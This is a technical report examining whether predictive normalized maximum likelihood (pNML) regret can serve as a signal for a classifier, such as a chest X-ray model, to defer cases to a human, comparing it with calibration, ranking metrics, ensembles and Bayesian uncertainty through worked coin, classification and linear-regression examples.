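# Description-length uncertainty as a signal for AI systems to defer to humans

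## What must a signal do before it can tell a model to hand over to a human?

Description-length uncertainty measures how unsure a machine-learning model should be about a new input. It comes from the minimum description length principle, a rule in information theory for choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data. This report examines a version called predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML), which refits the model with each possible answer to the new input and checks how many of those answers it could fit. The proposed use is for an AI system to hand cases with high scores to a person. Whether pNML is good at this depends on what any uncertainty measure must do to identify those cases.

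A model that reads chest X-rays might label each one "disease" or "no finding", or refer the scan to a radiologist. Referring a scan is an example of deferral, in which a model passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. A trigger is a score with a threshold, and scans that score above the threshold go to the radiologist. Coverage is the share of scans the model decides itself, so a model that refers 150 scans out of 1,000 has a coverage of 85%. Earlier papers also suggested handing uncertain cases to humans. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, imagined a post office whose sorting machine passes uncertain zip codes to a person. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote that control should pass to doctors when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

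After a model is trained, the clinic may get a new scanner or begin to admit younger patients. Such changes cause distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tests image classifiers on such shifts, including new mammography scanners and retina photographs from other equipment and other places. An extreme case is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a knee X-ray sent to the chest model by mistake.

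### Two kinds of uncertainty

A faint shadow on a scan may be a tumour or an old scar. If half of all such shadows are tumours and nothing in the image separates them from scars, more X-rays won't help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome itself. If a patient has a metal implant and the training data contained none, the model's answer is also unreliable, but a few hundred labelled scans with implants might fix this. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

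*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) matches each kind of uncertainty with a different form of abstention. In ambiguity rejection, the model withholds answers near the boundary between two labels, where aleatoric uncertainty is high. In novelty rejection, it withholds answers on inputs far from its training data. The paper's example is a medical system that gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training set.

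Both kinds produce errors, but a human can help more with one than the other. A radiologist has probably seen many implants, but will read the ambiguous shadow no better than the model does without further information, such as the patient's history or another test. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that human experts often do have information the model lacks. A trigger may also respond to only one kind. The forum post *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A dozen models trained to bet on it will all bet on heads. Their agreement suggests no uncertainty, yet they lose almost half their bets.

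### Chow's rule

Suppose a hospital loses 10 units from a wrong label and 1 unit from a review by a radiologist who never errs. If the model's label has a chance p of being wrong, the expected loss is 10p if the model decides and 1 if it defers, so deferring is better when p exceeds 0.1. The model should therefore keep a scan with a 3% chance of error, where its expected loss is 0.3, and hand over a scan with a 25% chance, where its expected loss is 2.5.

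This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which the model answers when the expected loss of its best answer is below the loss from rejecting, and rejects when it is above. If all errors carry the same loss, the loss from a review can be written as a fraction c of the loss from an error (here 0.1). The model then rejects when the most likely label has a probability of at most 1 − c, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states. For the X-ray model, this means deferring whenever the probability of disease lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

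Different errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. If p is the probability of disease, answering "no finding" has an average loss of 50p, and answering "disease" has an average loss of 5(1 − p). Both exceed the review's loss of 1 when p is between 0.02 and 0.8, so the radiologist receives many scans that are probably clear and few that are probably diseased.

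The rule asks for less than it seems to. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that one need only know on which side of the threshold a probability falls: with a cutoff at 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. But the side has to be right, and here lies the standard objection. Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the probabilities exactly, which, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes, nobody does in practice. Return to the first set of costs, and suppose the model reports a 5% chance of error on a group of scans where it is in fact wrong 20% of the time. The rule keeps them, at an average cost of 2 each, when a review would have cost 1. (Real reviewers also make mistakes and become overloaded, which moves the threshold again.)

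### Calibration and ranking

A threshold derived from costs thus needs calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

Many hospitals cannot weigh a missed tumour against an hour of a radiologist's time, because the two have no common unit, but they can work with a fixed limit on how many scans radiologists review. If 1,000 scans arrive each day and the radiologists can read 100, the best policy is to send them the 100 scans on which the model is most likely to be wrong. The hospital can do this by ranking the scans correctly, without knowing the probabilities. Franc and colleagues define a proper uncertainty score as one that is lower for one input than for another whenever the first has the lower expected loss. Any such score, with a suitable threshold, yields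 the optimal policy for a fixed coverage. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, derive the correct order for the case of two labels, calibrated probabilities and a perfect reviewer. Reviewing a scan with disease probability p lowers the chance of error by min(p, 1 − p), so the scans with p closest to 0.5 should go first.

A model can be well calibrated without ranking its cases well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If a model is right on 90% of scans and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which scans to defer. Another model might rank its scans perfectly but report only confidences between 0.95 and 0.99. Chow's threshold of 0.9 would then defer none of the scans, however many the model got wrong.

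Calibration and ranking also differ in how easily they can be repaired. The usual way to repair calibration is to fit a correction on held-out labelled data after training. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that if the correction is monotone (higher scores stay higher), the model accepts exactly the same cases at any given coverage as before. The most popular correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant. This never changes the order of cases by confidence when there are two labels, but can change it slightly when there are more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed selection. Some corrections make selection worse, such as histogram binning, which gives every case within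 a band the same score and so makes the choice among them arbitrary.

A trigger that ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated is therefore preferable to one that is well calibrated but ranks them poorly, provided that labelled data from the population now in use are available to correct it. This condition matters because calibration errors vary with the model and the data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data, whereas Guo and colleagues had found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. Under Chow's rule, an underconfident model wastes the radiologists' time by sending them cases it could have handled. Temperature scaling largely corrected the underconfidence on familiar images, but on the most severely corrupted ones it left one of the models, EVA, worse calibrated than it was before scaling.

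### How to score a signal

The table illustrates the standard measures with five scans, listed from most to least confident. The last two columns give the coverage and the errors among the decided scans if the model decides every scan down to that row and defers the rest.

| Scan | Confidence | Label | Squared error | Coverage | Errors among decided scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 | 20% | 0 of 1 |
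| B | 0.90 | right | 0.01 | 40% | 0 of 2 |
| C | 0.80 | wrong | 0.64 | 60% | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0.70 | right | 0.09 | 80% | 1 of 4 |
| E | 0.60 | wrong | 0.36 | 100% | 2 of 5 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the groups b.

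Groups of width 0.25 put scans A, B and C in one group, with an average confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.667. D and E form another, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.5. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.217 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.19. With groups of width 0.1, each scan is in its own group, and the ECE of the same five predictions rises to 0.37. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this dependence on grouping a major limitation of ECE, particularly on small test sets.

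The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the probability given to each label and the truth, coded as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For the five scans it is 0.22, and lower is better. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) explain in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that it is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Some papers don't divide by the number of labels, which makes their figures larger.

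AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If errors are the positives and the score is lack of confidence, the table has six pairs of one error and one correct label. The error has the lower confidence in five of them (all but C against D), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random score would get 0.5. Researchers also use AUROC with unfamiliar inputs as the positives, and a signal that detects unfamiliar inputs well may still be bad at finding errors.

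The risk-coverage curve plots the last column of the table, the selective risk, against coverage. Selective risk is the error rate on the cases the model keeps, and it averages 0.20 here. This average also falls as the model's overall accuracy rises, so it helps to compare it with the average under perfect ranking. With perfect ranking, a model that is right 60% of the time would make no errors until coverage passed 60%, and its average would be 0.13. Rabanser and Papernot measure the shortfall from perfect ranking in terms of accuracy and call it the selective-classification gap.

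Shrinking the five confidences to 0.70, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52 lowers the ECE from 0.19 to 0.006, using groups of width 0.25. The Brier score improves a little, to 0.21, but the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve do not change. A radiologist with time for two scans still receives D and E, so the error on C is not caught.

### The rival signals

The signal that takes the least computation is the confidence the network already outputs. The network's last layer produces one number per label, and the softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total, so that they resemble probabilities. The largest is the softmax confidence. It is competitive with other signals on familiar data, and Rabanser and Papernot included it as a baseline because a large earlier study had found it hard to beat.

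Softmax confidence is especially suspect on unfamiliar inputs because of how many networks are built. Most image networks of the 2010s used ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and applies a single linear formula in each. If an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays within one region, and from there the gap between the largest output and the rest grows linearly. If the gap between two labels grows by 0.5 per step, softmax confidence is 62% after one step and above 99% after ten. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the network. Temperature scaling only increases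 how far the input must be scaled before confidence gets that high.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to X-rays, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they also report high confidence on bounded images unrelated to the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers one remedy, which is to add an extra class to the network. It proves that, for ReLU networks, this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

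Deep ensembles train several networks and average their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five, each trained on all the data from a different random start. If all five give the ambiguous shadow a 50% chance of disease, the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If three give the scan with the implant 95% and two give it 5%, the average is still near 50%, but the disagreement suggests missing knowledge. Five networks need five times the training and five times the computation per scan that one network needs.

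The remaining rivals approximate a Bayesian calculation. A Bayesian would keep every setting θ of the network's weights, weigh each by its plausibility given the training data D, and average the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, and the methods differ in what they substitute for p(θ | D).

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training, run the same scan through the network many times, and take the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. Gal and Ghahramani derive the method as an approximation to a known Bayesian model. The forum post on neural uncertainty estimation calls the procedure "theoretically silly"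 but says it works fairly well in experiments.

The Laplace approximation measures how sharply a trained network's training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The steeper the rise, the more tightly the data constrain the weights, because fewer other values would fit nearly as well. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, use this curvature to build a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the trained weights. The full curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so researchers often apply the method only to the last layer and hold the rest fixed.

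SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian, but to the weights a network passes through during training. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) keep training an already trained network at a high, constant learning rate, so that its weights move among good solutions, and record the weights' average and variation. They then draw sets of weights from the fitted distribution and average the predictions those weights produce. This adds little computation to training, but it requires storing several extra copies of the weights and running the network once for every draw.

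Of these rivals, ensembles have the strongest record under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks and found ensembling among the most effective ways to keep calibration robust, with the best results when the members started from large pretrained models. They did not test Bayesian methods but cite a comparison in which ensembles beat any single Bayesian method. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. Shift also makes ranking less reliable. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, and on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal, and abstaining on low-confidence cases no longer left only the easy ones.

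## How does a code length become a measure of uncertainty?

Softmax confidence, ensembles and the Bayesian approximations use models trained before the new input arrives. pNML also trains on the new input, once with each possible label. The justification comes from data compression, where a code has to work well for data not yet seen.

### Short codes for probable outcomes

Suppose a clinic reports each X-ray to a hospital as a string of zeros and ones. Half of its scans are clear, a quarter show an old scar, an eighth show a fracture and an eighth show a tumour. Two bits per scan would distinguish the four findings, but the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, in that order, use fewer bits on average. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the hospital can always tell where one ends. The average length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

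A finding with probability p has a codeword of length −log₂ p: 1 bit for 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. The Kraft inequality makes this link general. For any code of this kind, the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, as probabilities do, where L is the length of each codeword. Conversely, every probability distribution has a code with lengths −log₂ p, apart from rounding up to whole bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) uses this correspondence to treat codes and probability distributions as interchangeable.

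Code length can therefore score predictions. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the label takes 0.15 bits to encode, and at a probability of 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits. Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the log loss, and most classifiers learn by minimising it over their training data. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses the same measure to choose between models.

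### Extra bits over the best model in hindsight

The clinic in the example knew how common each finding was. More often, people have only a family of candidate distributions, such as all coins whose chance of heads θ lies between 0 and 1. A single distribution determines a code, but a family does not, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*

For two tosses, the best coin in hindsight is the one whose θ equals the observed share of heads. If both tosses were heads, θ = 1, which gives the sequence a probability of 1 and a code length of 0 bits. If one was heads and the other tails, θ = 1/2, which gives a probability of 1/4 and a code length of 2 bits. No real code can achieve all these lengths, because the choice of θ depends on tosses the receiver has not yet seen. The best-fit probabilities of the four possible sequences are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and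 1, which add up to 2.5, but the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most 1.

The regret of a code is the number of extra bits it needs compared with the best model in hindsight. If q is the distribution behind the code and θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter, then

regret = −log q(data) − [−log p(data | θ̂)].

In 1987 Yurii Shtarkov found the distribution that minimizes the largest regret. This distribution, called normalized maximum likelihood (NML), divides each sequence's best-fit probability by the sum of the best-fit probabilities of all sequences. For two coin tosses, it gives 0.4 to each unmixed sequence (HH and TT) and 0.1 to each mixed one (HT and TH), and its regret is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, on all four. Rissanen argued in 1996 that NML was the purest form of the MDL principle.

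Grünwald and Roos call the logarithm of the total the model's complexity. A family with one member has a complexity of zero, and complexity rises as the family grows, because a larger family has members that fit more of the possible datasets well. For the coin, complexity grows with half the logarithm of the number of tosses and reaches about 5.3 bits at 1,000 tosses.

NML is awkward for prediction because it normalizes over all sequences of a fixed length. Two heads have a probability of 0.4 in the code for two tosses, but the sequences that begin with two heads have a combined probability of 0.397 in the code for three. Rissanen and Roos conclude from such inconsistencies, in *Conditional NML Universal Models*, that NML cannot be used for prediction. Bartlett (2013) lists the need to know the length in advance as one of NML's two major drawbacks.

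### Normalizing over one new label

A classifier has a simpler task. Its training set is already complete, and only the label of the new input is missing, so it can normalize over the possible values of that one label. Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, proposed this as a general method of supervised learning and named it predictive normalized maximum likelihood. For a training set D and a new input x, it has four steps:

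1. Add x to the training set with one of the possible labels, y.
2. Refit the model to the enlarged set, which gives parameters θ̂(y).
3. Record the probability that the refitted model gives to y.
4. Do the same for every other label, then divide each recorded probability by their sum K.

In symbols,

q(y | x) = p(y | x, θ̂(y)) / K, where K = Σ p(y′ | x, θ̂(y′)), summed over all labels y′.

The pNML regret is log K. Suppose the X-ray model gives "disease" a probability of 0.9 after refitting with that label, and gives "no finding" a probability of 0.6 after refitting with that one. K is the sum of these two probabilities, 1.5. Dividing each by K gives the pNML probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, and the regret is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits.

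Fogel and Feder measure this regret against an imaginary learner that they call a genie. In *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, Bibas (2024) writes that the genie is given the true label of the new input, has to choose a model from the given family, and is not told which example is the new one. Without the last restriction, it could ignore the training data and choose whichever model gave the true label the highest probability, and no real learner could come close to its performance. The restriction forces it to fit all the examples together, so it chooses θ̂(y) for the true label y.

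The proof that pNML has the smallest possible worst-case regret is short. If the true label is y, the regret of pNML is

log p(y | x, θ̂(y)) − log q(y | x) = log K.

The label has cancelled out, so the regret is the same whichever label is true. Any other distribution must give at least one label a lower probability than pNML does, because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. If that label is true, the other distribution's regret is greater than log K, so its worst-case regret is higher than pNML's.

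The proof makes no assumption about where the data came from, so the new scan need not resemble the training scans. This makes the method attractive under distribution shift. But the guarantee is only relative to the genie. *Deep pNML* (Bibas, Fogel and Feder, 2019) notes that the log loss of pNML equals the genie's loss plus the regret, and compares the regret to an insurance payment against large losses. If no model in the family can predict a label well, the genie's loss is high, so pNML's loss is high even when the regret is low.

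The regret is bounded. Each recorded probability is at most 1, so K cannot exceed the number of labels, and the regret is at most 1 bit for two labels and 3.32 bits for ten. Fogel and Feder show that the regret cannot be negative. No other model fits D better than the one fitted to D alone, so a refit that includes (x, y) can match or improve the overall fit only by giving y at least as much probability as before. The earlier probabilities added up to 1 across the labels, so K is at least 1 and the regret is at least 0. The regret is 0 when the choice of label makes no difference to the fitted model.

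Fogel and Feder acknowledge that their definition may make an unfair comparison, because the learner knows which example is new and the genie does not. They also consider a version that leaves out each example in turn and averages the regrets, but they found only upper bounds for it, not an optimal solution. The genie's choice is also undefined when several models fit the enlarged set equally well but give the new label different probabilities. One remedy is to fix a training procedure and use whatever model it produces. The equal-regret argument still works if the genie uses the same procedure, but the regret could now be negative, because training on a label with an imperfect procedure may not raise that label's probability.

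### The coin in full

For a coin there is no input x, and refitting just means counting again. Suppose a coin has shown k heads in n tosses. If the next toss is heads, the best-fitting coin has k + 1 heads in n + 1 tosses, and gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 1). If it is tails, the best-fitting coin gives tails a probability of (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). The sum is

K = (k + 1)/(n + 1) + (n − k + 1)/(n + 1) = (n + 2)/(n + 1).

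Dividing the first term by K gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts. Roos, Silander and colleagues note the equivalence in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning using Factorized NML Universal Models*.

After four heads in four tosses, ordinary maximum likelihood gives tails a probability of zero, so encoding a single tail would take infinitely many bits. *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (Ollivier, 2015) uses the reverse case, a coin that has shown only tails, to explain why maximum likelihood is generally unsafe for prediction. After the same four heads, pNML gives heads a probability of 5/6 and tails 1/6, with a regret of log₂(6/5), or 0.263 bits.

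The regret is the same whether the fifth toss is heads or tails. If it is heads, pNML uses 0.263 bits and the genie, whose coin always lands heads, uses none. If it is tails, pNML uses 2.585 bits. The genie's coin now has a 0.8 probability of heads, to match four heads in five tosses, so the genie uses 2.322 bits and the difference is again 0.263. A bolder forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.9 would have a regret of only 0.15 bits after another head, but 1 bit after a tail.

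The table compares the regret with the entropy of the next toss. The entropy is the toss's average code length under the pNML probabilities, and it measures how unpredictable the toss is overall.

| Heads so far | pNML probability of heads | Entropy (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.263 |
| 4 of 4 | 5/6 | 0.65 | 0.263 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0014 |

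The regret depends only on the number of tosses, because the number of heads does not appear in the formula for K. It is the same after two heads in four tosses as after four heads in four. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the next toss is as unpredictable as a coin toss can be, but the regret is small because one more result would hardly change the estimate of the coin's bias. The regret therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data rather than noise.

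An X-ray model with 1,000 past examples would have a regret close to zero on the ambiguous shadows, half of which are tumours. If it deferred only when the regret was high, it would decide them all and be wrong about half. The pNML probabilities do show the problem, because the most likely label has a probability of only 1/2. Chow's rule would use those probabilities, while the regret is better suited to novelty rejection.

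Laplace's rule is optimal only for this definition of regret. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) describes an older criterion that compares a forecaster with the coin's true probabilities, averages over the tosses that coin would produce, and uses the average for the worst coin. Under that criterion, the best constant to add to both counts is about 0.509 instead of 1. After four heads in four tosses, adding 0.509 gives heads a probability of about 0.90, while Laplace's rule gives 0.83.

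The name "conditional NML" can also mislead, because it refers to more than one formula. Roos and Rissanen, in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*, use it for a version that compares how well the refitted coins explain the whole sequence, including the earlier tosses. After one head, two heads have a best-fit probability of 1, and a head followed by a tail has 1/4, so this version gives another head a probability of 4/5. pNML compares only the probabilities of the new toss, which gives 2/3. In neural network papers, such as Zhou and Levine's *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (2020), the name CNML generally refers to the pNML formula.

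### A classifier in two dimensions

Every coin toss is equally informative about the next one, but some of a classifier's training examples are much more informative about a given input than others, so the regret varies from input to input. *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that has seen only sedans and large buses. The buses are both longer and taller than the sedans, so a rule based on length and a rule based on height fit the training data equally well. A limousine is long and low, so the length rule labels it a bus and the height rule labels it a sedan.

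Zhou and Levine illustrate this with points on a plane. The training points form two clusters, one for each class, and the model is logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line. They place a new point far from both clusters, where the trained model confidently assigns it to the first class. When they refit the model with the new point labelled as the second class, the line moves so that the point falls on the other side, and the model still classifies every training point correctly. If the two refits assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 to the labels they were fitted with, K is 1.96, the regret is 0.97 bits and the pNML probabilities are almost equal.

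For a point in the middle of the first cluster, no straight line can fit the second label without misclassifying the neighbours. The refits might give their labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, so K is 1.01 and the regret is 0.014 bits. A third point might lie where many examples of both classes overlap. If each refit gives its own label a probability of 0.51, K is 1.02 and the regret is 0.03 bits. The pNML probabilities are 50–50, as they nearly were for the distant point, but the regret is about thirty times smaller.

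Fogel and Feder simulate an even simpler classifier, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Label 1 has one probability below a threshold and another above it, and the learner has to estimate the threshold and both probabilities. The regret is highest near the threshold, where one new label can move the estimated threshold. This region narrows as the training set grows. Elsewhere, one more label changes only the frequency of label 1 on its side, much as one more toss changes the frequency of heads for a coin, and the regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N training examples. When the threshold is off-centre, the regret is higher on the shorter side, which contains fewer examples.

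Fogel and Feder conclude that the regret may let a learner "know when it does not know". Whether it does depends on which models the family contains. A family flexible enough to fit any label to any input would give a high regret everywhere, while a rigid family can give a low regret even for an unfamiliar input. Suppose the vehicle classifier uses only length and height, and a motorcycle arrives that is shorter and lower than every sedan. The sedans lie between it and the buses, so no straight line can put the motorcycle and the buses on one side and the sedans on the other. With plenty of sedans in the training data, the regret is low and the classifier labels the motorcycle a sedan with high confidence.

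Bibas derives the same pattern for a single-layer network. The regret is low if the input lies along directions in which the training data vary a lot, or if it is far from the decision boundary. An unfamiliar input can be far from the boundary, so it can also have low regret. The minimax proof also does not imply that low regret means few errors. Fogel and Feder only conjectured that an ordinarily trained model generalizes well where the regret is small.

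### Code lengths for whole datasets

Most other description-length measures score a dataset or a trained network as a whole. The oldest, the two-part code, first describes a model and then describes the data using that model. To send the results of 1,000 coin tosses, a sender could choose the probability of heads, θ, from the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and then encode the tosses using that probability. A finer grid would fit the tosses better, but describing θ would take more bits. A variational code uses a distribution over a network's possible weights instead of a single setting. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is then the divergence of that distribution from another one fixed in advance.

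A prequential code does not describe the model at all. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network. Both have the inputs of a training set, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first label in the code that the network's prediction implies, both of them train their copies on it in the same way, and she goes on to the next. The total length is

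Σ −log p(y_i | x_i, θ_(i−1)), summed over the examples i,

where θ_(i−1) stands for the weights after the first i − 1 examples. If Laplace's rule takes the place of the network, four heads in a row cost 1 + 0.585 + 0.415 + 0.322 = 2.32 bits.

Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as the prequential length minus the number of examples times the final network's average loss on test data. If 1,000 labels take 600 bits to send, and the final network's average test loss is 0.4 bits per label, the excess is 200 bits. The excess estimates how much usable information the network has absorbed from its training data. Random labels give an excess near zero, since they contain nothing that helps with new cases. The paper's purpose is to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one.

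Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's code length for the training labels instead, so they need no test data. On CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10, the correlation between this prequential regret and the networks' generalization error exceeded 0.9. The regret could help a hospital choose between two X-ray models, but the chosen model could not use it to decide which scans to hand over, because it is the same for every scan. The prequential sum has a separate term for each example, but calculating that term requires the correct label, which the model lacks when it decides whether to defer.

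Scoring a single input therefore takes another step. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) provides one possible method for simple models such as logistic regression. It proves that if some forecaster can achieve low regret over a whole sequence, then with high probability the true parameters lie in a small set determined by the data. One could then check how widely the predictions for a new input vary across that set.

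## Does it measure anything that Bayesian uncertainty does not?

A high pNML regret means that the model could fit many different labels to the new input. Bayesian uncertainty is also high when many models remain plausible given the data. For neural networks, nobody can compute either quantity exactly, so a difference between the two in an experiment may come from the approximations. Linear regression avoids this problem because both quantities have exact solutions.

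### Linear regression

Suppose a clinic uses a straight line to predict blood pressure from age. The model is y = x′θ + noise, where x contains the number 1 and the patient's age, θ contains the line's intercept and slope, and the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ. If the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, the leverage of a new input is

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

Leverage, h, measures how unusual an input is compared with the training inputs. If the clinic has data on 20 patients with an average age of 40 and a standard deviation of 4 years, h is 0.1 for a 44-year-old and about 4 for a 76-year-old.

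To find the pNML regret, add the new patient with an assumed blood pressure y and refit the line. If the original line predicted ŷ, the refitted line moves towards y and leaves a gap of only (y − ŷ)/(1 + h). At h = 4, it closes four-fifths of the distance. The refitted model therefore gives y a density of

(1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²(1 + h)²)).

Blood pressure is continuous, so K is an integral over y instead of a sum. The curve is as tall as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ but 1 + h times as wide, so the area under it is 1 + h. The regret is log(1 + h), and the pNML prediction is a Gaussian around ŷ with a standard deviation of (1 + h)σ. *A New Look at an Old Problem* (2019) applied pNML to linear regression, and Bibas gives the derivation. (Bibas's summary has the variance growing by a factor of 1 + h, but the equations show that the standard deviation does.)

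A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over θ held before seeing any data. With a flat prior, which treats all values of θ alike, the Bayesian prediction has the same centre ŷ. The uncertainty about θ that remains after seeing the data adds σ²h to the noise variance σ², so the prediction's standard deviation is √(1 + h)σ.

| | h = 0.1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| pNML regret | 0.14 bits | 2.32 bits |
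| pNML standard deviation | 1.10σ | 5.00σ |
| Bayesian standard deviation | 1.05σ | 2.24σ |
| Outcomes inside pNML's 95% interval, if the line is right | 96% | 99.999% |
| Outcomes inside the Bayesian 95% interval, if the line is right | 95% | 95% |

The regret and both standard deviations rise with h, so they rank patients identically. If the staff can check ten patients a day, all three measures select the same ten. But an absolute threshold gives different results. If the clinic defers whenever the standard deviation exceeds 2σ, it defers patients with h above 1 under pNML, but only those with h above 3 under the Bayesian method.

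The two methods also differ in calibration. If the true relation is a straight line, the Bayesian intervals are exactly right and pNML's are too wide. But the clinic has no data near age 76, and the relation may bend. If the line is off by 6σ at that age, the Bayesian 95% interval contains only 23% of outcomes, while pNML's contains 96%. The extra width does not depend on how far the relation actually bends, so if the line is off by 15σ, pNML's interval contains only about 1%.

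No other prior would give Bayesian predictions the same widths as pNML. With constant noise, the variance of any Bayesian prediction from this model is σ² + x′Cx, where C is the covariance of θ after seeing the data. This variance grows at most with the square of the distance from the training data, while the pNML variance, (1 + h)²σ², grows with the fourth power. In this model, then, pNML produces predictions that Bayesian averaging cannot, but it ranks the inputs in the same order as Bayesian averaging with a flat prior.

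### The price of a worst-case guarantee

If the line is right, pNML's wider prediction needs on average 0.58 more bits than the Bayesian prediction at h = 4, and 0.003 more at h = 0.1. In return, it limits the regret from large errors. If the 76-year-old's blood pressure turns out to be 10σ from the prediction, the Bayesian regret against the genie is 12.7 bits, while pNML's is still 2.3. The Bayesian regret grows with the square of the error, so it has no upper limit.

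Fogel and Feder defend this caution by allowing that an adversary who knows the learner's procedure may choose the label. That is a reasonable model of someone trying to fool a spam filter, but no one chooses a patient's blood pressure to fool the learner. pNML protects equally against every outcome, including those that any doctor would rule out, and this makes its predictions more cautious for every patient. The case for the extra caution is strongest where the clinic has little reason to trust the line, which is also where h is large and pNML adds the most caution.

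The amount of caution is adjustable, because Fogel and Feder describe a range of learners that give the training data more or less weight relative to the new example. In linear regression, giving the new example weight w changes the standard deviation to (1 + wh)σ. At w = 1/2 this is 1.05σ for h = 0.1, which matches the Bayesian figure, and 3σ for h = 4, still wider than the Bayesian 2.24σ.

### A factor of two

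A Bayesian can score an input by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the model's weights from learning the input's label. In the blood-pressure example, this is ½ log(1 + h), exactly half the pNML regret. Combining the formulas of two papers gives a similar relation for neural networks, with the same factor of a half.

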